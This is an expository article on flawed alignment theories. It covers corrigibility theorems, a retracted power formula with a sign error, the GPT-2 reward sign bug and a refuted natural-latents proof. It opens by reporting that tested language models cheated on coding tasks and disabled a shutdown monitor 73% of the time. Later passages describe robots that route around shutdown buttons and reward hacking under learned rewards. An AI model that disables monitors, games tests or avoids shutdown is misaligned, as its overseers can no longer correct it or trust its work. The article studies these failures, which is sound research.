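Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, although they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. This shows that the models could follow such a goal when told to, but Hudson leaves it to future experiments to test whether training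 would instil it.

The theorem covers goals that do not include keeping the same goal for its own sake. Its guarantee of equal performance lasts only until the first request for an update, and requires that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. That condition fails if others can tell what the agent's goal is and treat the agent differently because of it, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem might. Refusing an update must also have no downside for the agent, and preventing one by other means must have at least a small downside.

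The published objections so far seem to be mainly Hudson's own. An agent that accepts updates can do serious damage before anyone sends one, and it may block shutdown as a side effect of something else. Carey's last game shows that a very small gain is enough to cause the second problem. Suppose the faulty robot has the transformed version of its goal and gains 0.01 by going round the button. Scored as if the robot refused all updates, the route past the button is worth 2 + 52θ and the route round it is worth 0.01 more. The bonus for accepting updates is the same on both routes, so the robot goes round. It would accept an instruction to shut down, but nobody can give it one, and when θ = 1 the human loses 50.

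This robot is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it would take the same route if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update, so the theorem holds. If the detour instead carried a penalty of 0.01, the robot would go past the button and accept shutdown. Hudson advises building update channels so that disrupting them always carries a penalty for the agent, which is close to Carey's requirement that a robot have a small incentive to keep its shutdown module.

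## A misplaced minus sign: the power formula for corrigible AI

Carey put a sign error into his robot on purpose to see what would happen. In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a formula for corrigibility with a minus sign he had chosen deliberately and for a sensible reason. Seventeen months later he announced that an AI maximising the formula would do what people asked only when they asked for something they didn't want, and would otherwise make the world as bad as it could.

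### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposed Corrigibility as Singular Target. Earlier plans usually gave an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and tried to make it corrigible as well. Such an AI has a reason to resist correction, because changing its goal would interfere with the cure. Harms would give the AI no goal except corrigibility, so it would work on cancer only because the people in charge of it, whom he calls its principal, had asked. He hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws.

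Much of the proposal consists of stories. In one that *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) uses as a training example, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, even though it is kind, because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. Harms devised the formula to try to measure what the good examples have in common.

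### What the formula measures

In Harms's sense, people have power if the world responds to their actions in a way that suits their values. His formula takes how well things go by someone's values when their action follows those values, and subtracts how well things go when it follows randomly drawn ones:

power(x) = E[v(d)] - E[v(d')].

- x is the environment, which includes the AI's policy.
- v is a value function, which gives every outcome a number, and v' is a second one. The formula draws both independently from a fixed distribution Q, which favours simple value functions.
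- d is the outcome when a person whose real values are v' takes an action that someone with values v would take.
- d' is the outcome when a person whose real values are v' takes an action that fits them.

Both terms score the outcome by v. The mismatch in the first term is intentional. Harms wanted the AI to respond to what people do rather than what it can read in their faces, so he asked whether an action expressing v would still lead to a good outcome by v if the person's face showed v'.

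He illustrated this with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at -50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meal is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 - 0.05 × 50 = 70 on average. If her orders came from random values, each dish would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, 56.7. If her servants get the order right only 70% of the time, her power falls to 31.2.

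Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and bring whatever they can tell she would like. She eats pizza every day, but her power is zero. The servants respond only to the values they can see, which are v' in both terms, so both terms come to 13.3. Harms subtracted the baseline so that people whose actions make no difference would have a power of exactly zero.

The full measure of corrigibility takes the power people have under the AI's policy, subtracts the power they would have if the AI did nothing, and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the AI changes people's actual values. Harms's AI would have a reason to wait for instructions even if it knew what the human wanted, because the formula averages over all the values in Q, whereas the robot in the off-switch theorem defers only while it is unsure.

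### Why obedience looked like the best policy

In his 2025 retraction, Harms simplified the formula by supposing that actions reveal exactly which values lie behind them, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. The AI's policy is then a function f with two inputs, the person's real values and the values their action expresses. Power becomes

E[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))].

He had reasoned that the AI could make the first term large by bringing about whatever v likes best, since the action reveals v. To make the second term small, it would have to bring about something v dislikes, but neither input in that term is v, so the AI could not tell what that was. Doing damage anyway might lower the first term. The best policy therefore seemed to be doing what the action asks for.

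The mistake is that f can compare its inputs. The inputs always match in the second term. In the first term they match only if v and v' are the same, and then the two terms are equal and cancel. So if the AI produces a terrible outcome whenever the inputs match, the difference between the terms is still zero when v and v' are the same, and the second term is lower in all other cases. The AI doesn't need to know v to do this, because some outcomes are terrible by almost anyone's values.

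### Two values and a ruinous rule

Harms made the argument in algebra, and the numerical example here is not his. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely values, wanting a garden or wanting a lake. The person scores the preferred outcome 1, the other outcome 0, and the ruin of everything -10. An obedient AI builds what the person asks for. A ruinous AI builds what the person asks for if they really want the other thing, and ruins everything if they want what they ask for.

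| v | v' | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | Garden | 1 - 1 = 0 | -10 - (-10) = 0 |
| Garden | Lake | 1 - 0 = 1 | 1 - (-10) = 11 |
| Lake | Garden | 1 - 0 = 1 | 1 - (-10) = 11 |
| Lake | Lake | 1 - 1 = 0 | -10 - (-10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruinous AI scores eleven times as much, and its score rises with the damage. If ruin is worth -1,000, the AI scores 500.5. The multiplier that protects people's values doesn't prevent this, because the AI can follow this rule without first changing anyone's values.

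People usually ask for what they want. When someone who wants a garden asks for a garden, the two inputs match and the AI ruins everything. It behaves well only towards people who ask for something different from what they want, such as a lake when they want a garden. Such people are rare in life, though they are common in the formula. Harms expected the AI to begin by making itself incorrigible, because that is an easy way to ruin things by most people's standards.

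The AI needs some evidence of people's values besides their requests to score higher by ruining things, but weak evidence is enough. If e is the probability that it misjudges whether the inputs match, the ruinous rule scores 5.5 - 10.5e. That is more than 0.5 as long as e is below about 0.476, so the AI only has to guess slightly better than a coin toss.

### Testing the repairs

Harms considered two repairs. One drops the subtracted term and leaves E[v(f(v', v))]. The other draws a third value function w, so that the inputs in the subtracted term no longer always match:

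E[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(w, v'))].

A reviewer of *0. CAST* suggested others, one of which seems to amount to halving the subtracted term.

We can try all three on the garden and the lake. We should also add a third kind of AI, because in 2024 Harms noticed, but left for later, that an AI might raise its score by making the outcomes that suit one person terrible for everyone else. Suppose this spiteful AI can build a garden worth 0.9 to people who want gardens and -10 to people who want lakes, or a lake worth 0.9 to people who want lakes and -10 to people who want gardens. It always builds the one people ask for.

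| Formula | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI | Spiteful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.45 |
| No subtracted term | 1 | -4.5 | 0.9 |
| Third value function | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.45 |
| Subtracted term halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.18 |

Without the subtracted term, the ruinous AI scores -10 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of -4.5. With the third value function, the subtracted term is -10 when w and v' match and averages 0.5 when they don't, for an overall average of -4.75. The score is therefore -4.5 - (-4.75) = 0.25.

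All three repairs rank obedience above ruin here, but halving the term works only because there are two values. With three equally likely values and three matching outcomes, the ruinous rule scores 2.33 and obedience only 0.83. With the third value function, obedience still wins however many equally likely values there are. But the ruinous AI scores 0.25 whether ruin is worth -10 or -1,000, because the same damage appears in both terms and cancels. The spiteful AI also still beats the obedient one by as much as before. Only dropping the subtracted term fixes both problems.

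Even that repair gives little weight to the normal case, in which the real and expressed values match. With a thousand equally likely values, they match in only one draw in a thousand, so obedience scores 1 and the ruinous rule scores 0.989. An AI that maximised the formula exactly would obey, but one trained to maximise it approximately might not learn to distinguish obedience from the ruinous rule.

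Harms also worried about how the AI would handle an ambiguous request if the term were dropped. Suppose three-quarters of the value functions in Q favour the garden, and someone asks only for "something nice". The repaired formula gives 0.75 for building a garden and 0.25 for a lake, whereas the original gives 0 for either. A clear request would let the AI score 1, so it has a reason to help people express themselves. But if most of the value functions favoured gathering resources, it might start gathering them while it waited. One commenter thought this would probably be fine if the AI replaced Q with a learned estimate of people's short-term goals.

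He thought the third value function would stop the AI from gaining anything by knowing people's real values. But it made the formula more complicated and left the minus sign in place, and the formula no longer matched his intuitive idea of power. It also requires the AI to plan as if people's values didn't affect what it does, and if they do, nobody can predict what will happen.

Harms discarded the formula mainly because he no longer trusted his mathematics. Dai had replaced UDT1 with a version that passed his own test, but Harms did not replace the formula and kept it as a cautionary tale. He added warnings to the original posts, including a note in *0. CAST* that his formalism "failed catastrophically".

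### How the flaw came to light

*0. CAST* thanks eight people for early feedback and a ninth for close collaboration. As far as Harms could tell, none of the researchers who read the work noticed the problem. He added that few people had scrutinised the mathematics and that, to his knowledge, no other MIRI researcher had vetted it seriously. The small size of the field may partly explain this. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded a month before the retraction, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

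Some readers did test the formula. One examined the multiplier, which penalises any difference between people's values and the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. An AI that avoided this penalty couldn't defend people against manipulation by others, even at their request. Harms agreed that the multiplier was inadequate.

Another reader asked why the AI wouldn't manipulate what people ask for. If pizza is the easiest dish to provide, the AI could make the queen order it every day. Harms answered by putting a fixed order of pizza into both terms. Each term then gives the average value of pizza, so the difference is zero and the queen has no power. This was a good check with a reassuring answer, but the zero depends on subtracting the baseline and is lost when the baseline is dropped. In the example with two values, an AI that makes everyone ask for a garden scores 0 under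 the original formula and 0.5 under the first repair, which is still less than the 1 an obedient AI scores.

The same reader then wrote that the single-step version looked fine and asked whether the formula could be extended to longer interactions. They wanted an AI that would start a task and shut down halfway through if told to, without first preventing anyone from telling it. Harms began a reply that grew into a long piece of mathematics. In the retraction, he said he had found the flaw while working on a toy problem at a reader's request, presumably this one. The flaw was in the single-step version that the reader had approved. A commenter on the retraction, apparently the same person, was still hoping for an answer to the original question.

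Harms had worked through examples himself in 2024, but they couldn't have exposed the error. The queen's servants were unreliable, obedient or able to read her mind, but none meant her harm, and the menu had nothing that everyone would hate. Suppose the menu also has a poisonous dish worth -100 by any values, the lowest score Harms allowed, and the queen always orders her favourite. Obedient servants give her a power of 80 - 13.3 = 66.7. Suppose instead that the servants poison her if she orders what she really likes and otherwise bring what she orders. The first term is then 2/3 × 80 - 1/3 × 100 = 20, because v' has a different favourite from v two-thirds of the time. The second term is -100, so her power is 120.

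In 2024, Harms worked out what a powerful AI would do. Before simplifying the formula, he assumed that the AI would bring about whatever was requested through the action. That assumption ruled out the ruinous rule before he could compare it with obedience.

Harms had already noticed a problem with the baseline. If Q were the real distribution of people's values, an AI could increase their power by making their values more random. In the garden and lake example, if 90% of people want gardens, an obedient AI scores 1 - (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If the AI shifts people's values until they are evenly split, it scores 0.5. The first term is 1 in both cases, so the whole incentive comes from the subtracted baseline. Harms prevented this by fixing Q in advance. In hindsight, this problem and the unresolved worry about spite were both signs that the error was in the baseline term.

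Harms now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values. One reader suggested he turn the episode into an exercise in which he would present the hopeful version, tell people it was dangerously broken, and ask them to find the flaw before reading on. The reader thought researchers had too little practice at attacking ambitious theories.

In June 2025, after the formula was posted but before it was retracted, Potham and Harms published their paper on the proposal. The paper doesn't print the formula, but one of its five suggested training methods is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward would be a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the paper cites the post containing the flawed formula. The paper is a research plan, not an experiment, and Harms had warned in 2024 against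 building any training process around his formula. Still, for five months a reader looking for a reward to train on would have found the flawed formula recommended as a starting point.

### Sign errors in code and in learned rewards

A sign error had already affected a real system at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model's writing natural, so the model wrote fluent text of the kind the raters liked least. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training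 had finished. OpenAI suggested letting any rater stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line.

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post, cites this bug as a reason to take outcomes worse than extinction more seriously. Harms regarded his own error as very weak evidence for the same concern. The two mistakes call for different checks. OpenAI's code didn't do what its authors meant, so comparing it with the intended formula would have revealed the bug. Harms's formula had the sign he intended, so checking it against his description would not have revealed the error. Slips in proofs are a third kind of mistake. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported an example, OpenAI's withdrawal of three mathematics preprints in October 2026.

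Sign errors can also arise in a learned reward, where nobody writes the sign down. Developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with eight possible answers, each described by six features. For three of the features, the learned reward adds 0.4 per unit, while the true reward subtracts 0.1. An answer with ten units of these features and none of the others would get 4 from the learned reward and -1 from the true one. Training most favours the two answers that have only these features, although their true reward is below average.

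### Does the proposal need a formula?

Harms's proposal had never depended on the formula. In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, Harms (2024) thought it more important to find a simple concept that people can point to than to devise a precise measure and train an AI on it. An admiring reader of *0. CAST* had paid little attention to the formalism and couldn't see why it would matter under current training methods. Developers using those methods could show a model many examples of corrigible behaviour, like the story of the pantry, and the formula's failure doesn't make those examples any better or worse.

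A commenter objected by quoting a passage that looks back on MIRI's corrigibility work and argues that a precise target helps even if developers train by example. Suppose someone wants to teach a machine to add, but knows only a few facts such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16. Without a general idea of addition, they will struggle to choose the training examples or tell whether the machine has learned the right thing.

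Harms moved closer to this second view in his retraction. He had hoped that people could recover from a near miss, because an almost corrigible AI would help them correct it. He now thought this would be harder, since a small change to an AI's internal workings can greatly change how corrigible it is. He also thought that developers without a good theory would soon run out of useful feedback. They could keep removing the warning signs they knew how to look for and end up with an AI that only seemed safe. A commenter replied that developers might need only small changes and could take care with larger ones. Another asked how anyone could tell whether developers were still close enough to true corrigibility, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to calculate this.

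The episode partly supports both views. A wrong formula can be much worse than none if someone trains a powerful AI to maximise it. But because Harms had written his idea as a formula, a few lines of algebra were enough to refute it, whereas a misleading set of examples has no equivalent test.

Others have continued to look for formulas. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate goal alongside preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Heitzig and Potham (2025) published a measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* three months before Harms's retraction. Their measure doesn't subtract a baseline. The robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it can't follow a rule that depends on whether people want what they ask for.

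Their measure roughly counts the goals a person can achieve. It takes the probability that the person would reach each goal, raises it to a power greater than 1, and adds up the results. The base-2 logarithm of the total is the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2(2) = 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, there are four goals with a probability of 1/2 each. With an exponent of 2, the total is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the person has 0 bits, so the robot has a reason to make outcomes reliable.

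The example of the garden, the lake and ruin works as a test here too. A robot that brings about whichever of the three a person asks for gives them log2(3) = 1.58 bits of power, while one that always brings about ruin gives them 0. But the measure counts goals without ranking them, so a choice between a garden and ruin is worth 1 bit, the same as a choice between a garden and a lake. Heitzig and Potham also have the robot add up power over time, which should count against ruin wherever it leaves people with fewer choices later.

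## Natural latents: a theorem refuted by computer search and proved again in another form

The flaw in Harms's formula went unnoticed for seventeen months, until he found it by algebra. A theorem about how concepts translate from one mind to another was refuted after about eight weeks. Two readers ran a computer search to see how far they could tighten the theorem's bound. The search found counterexamples, which they didn't believe at first.

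### When concepts translate

Two people, or a person and an AI system, can make the same predictions using different concepts, so a word that one of them uses may correspond to nothing in the other's model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that this won't happen.

Their two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same pair of observations. Each explains the pair with a latent variable, something the agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its model. Suppose the observations are whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether Alice has goose pimples. Temperature is an obvious latent, because it explains why the two tend to occur together. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

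- Mediation: once you know the latent, the mirror tells you nothing more about the skin, and the skin tells you nothing more about the mirror.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from the mirror alone, and also from the skin alone.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must capture everything the mirror and the skin have in common, which includes Alice's latent. The converse also holds. Bob could use either the mirror or the skin as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

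The exact temperature is not redundant. Suppose it is equally likely to be any whole number of degrees from 0 to 29, and fog and goose pimples both appear below 15. A foggy mirror still leaves 15 possible temperatures. A coarser latent (whether the temperature is below 15) passes both tests, because it can be determined from either sign.

The exact temperature does satisfy a weaker kind of redundancy. Once you know the state of the mirror, the skin adds no information about the temperature, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation "stochastic" if it also meets this weaker condition, and "deterministic" if it meets the stronger one. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner guarantee of translation.

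When the conditions hold exactly, a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, as the temperature example suggests. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. For example, goose pimples might start at 13 degrees or fail to appear. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the implication still holds in the approximate case, and offered $500 for a proof.

### Measuring the error

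To say how nearly a condition holds, they compare the actual distribution P with the distribution Q that would result if the condition held exactly. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q).

The sum runs over all outcomes and is measured in nats. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. With P and Q swapped, it is 0.37. The two figures differ because the sum weights each outcome's log ratio by its probability under the first distribution. An outcome that has zero probability under P adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is under Q.

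The weak redundancy error is how much information the skin adds about the latent once the mirror is known, or the reverse. The strong redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after looking at only the skin or only the mirror. This uncertainty is ln(15) = 2.7 nats for the exact temperature and 0 for the coarser latent.

The forum version of *Natural Latents* works through an approximate case and checks the result with a rough estimate. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. A script calculates that a person who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. In the rough estimate, the answer is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 0.06. The uncertainty in that range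 is roughly 1 bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits.

### The resampling theorem

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025), posted on LessWrong on 21 August 2025, announced a theorem that was meant to be a step toward proving the conjecture. The post starts with a latent L whose two weak redundancy errors are at most ε, then replaces its value with a new one, L', drawn using only the mirror. If L is "cold" on 70% of foggy mornings, L' is "cold" with probability 0.7 whenever the mirror is foggy. Once the mirror is known, the skin therefore gives no further information about L'. The theorem was supposed to guarantee that the opposite error, the information the mirror adds about L' once the skin is known, is at most 9ε.

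The proof has three steps.

1. Replace L by a variable that equals L with some probability and is otherwise a fixed blank. Every error in the theorem shrinks in proportion to that probability. A counterexample with large errors would therefore give one with errors as small as you like, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
2. When the errors are very small, replace KL divergence by 2 × Σ(√P - √Q)², its second-order approximation. This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, and it behaves like ordinary distance in space.
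3. Get from one end to the other in three hops, each with a length of at most √(ε/2). The total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

The authors also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest new error they found was about 4 times the sum of the two original errors, which suggested a limit of about 8ε. In the worst cases one original error was much larger than the other, so they expected the true limit to be nearer 4ε and a better proof to need only two hops. The search therefore seemed to confirm the theorem, with errors comfortably below its limit.

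Jeremy Gillen commented that the first step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious, though everything else made sense to him. The algebra in that step is correct, and the error was in how the second step used it.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") used resampling to turn an approximate stochastic latent into one that satisfies a redundancy condition exactly. It then improved that latent as far as possible and merged the values that could occur with the same observation, which left a deterministic latent. The authors had spent most of four months on this problem. They closed the $500 bounty and expected to build nearly all their later work on the result.

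They also rewrote their paper around deterministic latents, believing this lost no generality. The paper's translation theorem doesn't depend on resampling, so it still holds, but they can no longer be sure that the theorem's stronger condition excludes little.

### A ratio above ten

Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When it closed, they decided to study the published proof and improve its bound instead. According to their account, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they found the fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work and spent several more days understanding and verifying it.

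In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen explains that they had already worked through the proof carefully without finding the flaw and "felt confident of every step". They wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one. Instead, their program reported a new error more than 10 times the larger of the original errors, although the theorem allowed at most 9 times. Gillen was sure this was rounding error and spent a full day trying to trace it in the code.

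The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. In these cases, nearly all the probability sits on one outcome, and the result depends on the small remainder. If the remainder is 10^-17, the computer stores 1 - 10^-17 as exactly 1. The pair switched to sympy, a symbolic mathematics library that can carry as many digits as the user asks for, and the ratio stayed above 10. They then rechecked the proof and found the faulty step.

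Wentworth and Lorell immediately acknowledged that they had seen similar cases in their own search and had also put them down to numerical error, and they praised the pair for checking. Lakatos's pupil excluded counterexamples, which he called monsters, by changing the definition of a polyhedron. Nobody changed a definition here, but blaming numerical error had the same effect, because the counterexamples were never tested against the theorem.

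Sympy turned out to have a bug of its own, which occasionally dropped precision without warning, and Gillen and Harwood later moved to Mathematica.

### A counterexample by hand

The counterexamples found by computer are hard to read, but a version of the mirror example (the numbers here are not Gillen and Harwood's) refutes the theorem in the same way. In this version there are a trillion mornings, and the latent is "cold" exactly when Alice has goose pimples.

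| Mirror | Skin | Mornings | L | Resampled L' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | Goose pimples | 1 | Cold | Cold with probability 1/2 |
| Foggy | Smooth | 1 | Not cold | Cold with probability 1/2 |
| Clear | Smooth | All the rest | Not cold | Not cold |

Given the skin, the mirror adds no information about L, so that error is 0. Given the mirror, the skin adds information only on the two foggy mornings. On each of them, the mirror leaves L at 50/50 and the skin settles it, which adds ln(2) ≈ 0.69 nats. Averaged over all the mornings, the error is ε = 1.39 trillionths of a nat.

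For L', someone who sees only smooth skin puts the probability of "cold" at about half a trillionth. On the one morning when the skin is smooth and the mirror is foggy, the correct probability is one half. Correcting the estimate on that morning gains 0.5 × ln(10^12) + 0.5 × ln(0.5) = 13.47 nats. The clear mornings add another 0.5 trillionths in total, because the estimate there is very slightly too high. The new error is therefore 13.97 trillionths, or 10.1 times ε.

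With 10^24 mornings instead of 10^12, the ratio is about 20. It keeps growing as the foggy mornings get rarer, so no larger constant would make the theorem true. Gillen and Harwood, working with Lorell, also strengthened their own cases until the ratio was unbounded. One case that Wentworth and Lorell tested had probabilities of 10^-90. The theorem requires every combination of values to have a nonzero probability, but replacing the zeros here with positive numbers much smaller than the other probabilities barely changes the result.

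The example refutes the resampling theorem itself, but only a step in the proof of the larger theorem that used it. In Lakatos's terms, it is a global counterexample to the first theorem and a local one to the second. L satisfies mediation exactly and can be determined completely from the skin, while the uncertainty about L given the mirror is only 1.39 trillionths of a nat. L is therefore already an excellent deterministic latent, and resampling makes it worse.

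### Where the proof breaks

The second step assumes that if the divergence between two distributions is tiny, the distributions are close enough for a second-order approximation. Gillen and Harwood tested this with an event that has probability zp under one distribution and zq under the other, where z can be made as small as you like. If p = 100 and q = 1, the event is 100 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, however small z is.

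| z | KL divergence ÷ z | Second-order approximation ÷ z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 366.6 | 167.2 |
| 0.000001 | 361.5 | 162.0 |
| Limit as z goes to 0 | 361.5 | 162 |

The limits are 100 × ln(100) - 99 and 2 × (10 - 1)². The true divergence and the approximation both approach zero as z shrinks, but the divergence stays more than twice as large because one distribution always makes the event 100 times as likely as the other does. The first step of the proof shrinks errors in this way, making the event rarer without bringing the ratio of the two probabilities closer to 1. With p = 1.1 and q = 1, the limits are 0.00484 and 0.00476, so the approximation is good when the ratio is near 1.

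After rechecking the code and the algebra, the authors agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1. They had first thought the flaw might not be fatal, because the neglected third-order term is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, and the proof depends on how the two terms compare.

Lemma incorporation would have meant adding that requirement to the theorem, which would then have excluded latents with rare, surprising values. Nobody seems to have wanted that version. Within a few updates, the authors were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

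### Changing what counts as error

They posted their repair attempts in the same thread. One was a broad conjecture that if a distribution is forced to satisfy one condition and then another, the combined error is at most some constant times the sum of the errors from forcing each condition separately. This time Lorell searched for counterexamples before anyone had a proof, and quickly found some for the most general version. The authors kept the cases that still looked sound. After a night of work with a language model, they proved the conjecture for the two redundancy conditions, with a constant of 1.

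The mirror example obeys this smaller theorem. Forcing the mirror condition on L introduces an error of 1.39 trillionths of a nat, and forcing the skin condition introduces none. Forcing the mirror condition and then the skin condition gives 1.19, which is less than the sum. The refuted theorem's comparison of the same resampled distributions gives 13.97. This figure is larger because it is an average over the resampled distribution, which includes smooth-skinned "cold" mornings, each with a very high surprisal. The smaller theorem averages over the original distribution, where such mornings never happen.

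On 31 October, about two weeks after the refutation, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M).

M assigns every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q assigns it, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2 and no logarithm can exceed ln(2). The square root of this divergence is also a true distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality exactly, so the proof can bound the distance between two distributions by adding the distances between the intermediate ones.

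Suppose the error from resampling with the mirror is a and the other redundancy error is b. After resampling, the first error is 0 and the second is at most (2√a + √b)². If a and b both equal ε, this bound is 9ε, the same as in the refuted theorem. The new version also bounds the mediation error, which the old one left out. In the mirror example, a is 0.43 trillionths and b is 0, so the bound is 1.73 trillionths. The actual error after resampling is 0.39 trillionths, slightly less than before.

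It is unclear whether the new measure repairs the theorem or just defines the counterexample out of existence. Lorell acknowledged that it looked somewhat ad hoc beside KL divergence and that the choice needed a better justification. A reader objected that KL divergence is asymmetric for a reason, since it measures how much is lost by using a false model of a true distribution, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. The theorem is sound for the new measure, but the earlier proof that stochastic latents imply deterministic ones used KL divergence throughout and was not fixed.

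Another reader asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a program to search for counterexamples to the new theorem. The program found none, but the reader admitted to not having read the code. The search would have missed anything like the mirror example, because the program replaced every probability below 10^-10 with 10^-10 before calculating a divergence.

### Searching for a bad case of "there exists"

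The larger conjecture, that some good deterministic latent exists, was now open again. A single bad latent was enough to refute the resampling theorem, but this conjecture is harder to refute by search because you have to show that every deterministic latent is bad.

A reader of the original bounty announcement gave an example that amounts to two fair coins that match about 90% of the time, with a hidden stochastic latent whose largest error is 0.063 nats. The reader tried seven other latents, and each had a deterministic error more than 5 times as large. A latent they hadn't tried, whether both coins show heads, lowered the ratio to about 2.6. The reader then reported other distributions where that latent also failed, but could not rule out every alternative.

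Gillen and Harwood spent some of the following weeks on the problem. Their account starts from three deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of the first observation and a copy of the second. For two observations with two values each, the best of these has a total error of at most ln(2)/2 ≈ 0.35 nats. The conjecture would follow if they could show that every stochastic latent is bad whenever all three of these are bad.

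A commenter showed with a small example that this plan fails. In the example, each observation consists of two random bits, and the two observations share only the first bit. The shared bit is a natural latent with no error, but all three available latents have an error of 1 bit. The constant misses the 1 bit of shared information, and each copy of an observation includes 1 bit that the other observation doesn't reveal.

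The pair's numerical evidence still favoured the conjecture. When each observation had two possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three possible values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few caused by the optimiser getting stuck. They nearly proved the special case in which both observations have two equally likely values. They had no promising approach to the remaining cases, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

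### The constant 1771

About ten months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof written in Lean, the result of roughly a month of experiments with language models. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1771 times the sum of the three errors of any stochastic latent. Lorell declined to give the argument in prose, calling it unfit "for even impolite human company".

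The conclusion of the refuted proof therefore held, although the step used to reach it could not be saved. In some ways the new theorem is stronger than the one Lorell was aiming for, but its constant of 1771 makes it weak in practice. For two observations with two values each, one of the three simple latents always has an error of at most 0.35 nats. The theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors total less than 0.35/1771, or about 0.0002 nats.

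Anthropic's Fable soon lowered the constant to 698, and a later contribution lowered it to 96, which raises that threshold to 0.0036 nats. A reader also proved in Lean that no constant below 1.948 can work. Lorell had estimated the true value at about 1.838, which recurred in his tests and was close to what Gillen and Harwood had found. As with the original 8ε, the searches had missed the worst case, and the largest ratio found by a search can only give a lower bound on the largest that exists.

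Lorell still wants a smaller constant, because he expects a nearly tight proof to show why the theorem is true. If the smallest constant that works is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably reveals little about why the theorem holds.

### Checking that Lean proved the right thing

People who don't want to read a proof have to rely on its statement alone. One commenter warned that an AI system can easily prove something other than what the user intended, even when the proof is short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, likewise advises readers to run some tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code.

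The best check came from another commenter, who had written their own Lean version of the conjecture without AI, before Lorell's announcement. With a few lines of connecting code, Lorell's proof also worked for that version. If Lorell's definitions had contained a mistake, a second person working alone would have been unlikely to make the same one. The commenter then ran the result through Comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's usual checking, and concluded that they didn't have to trust any AI output.

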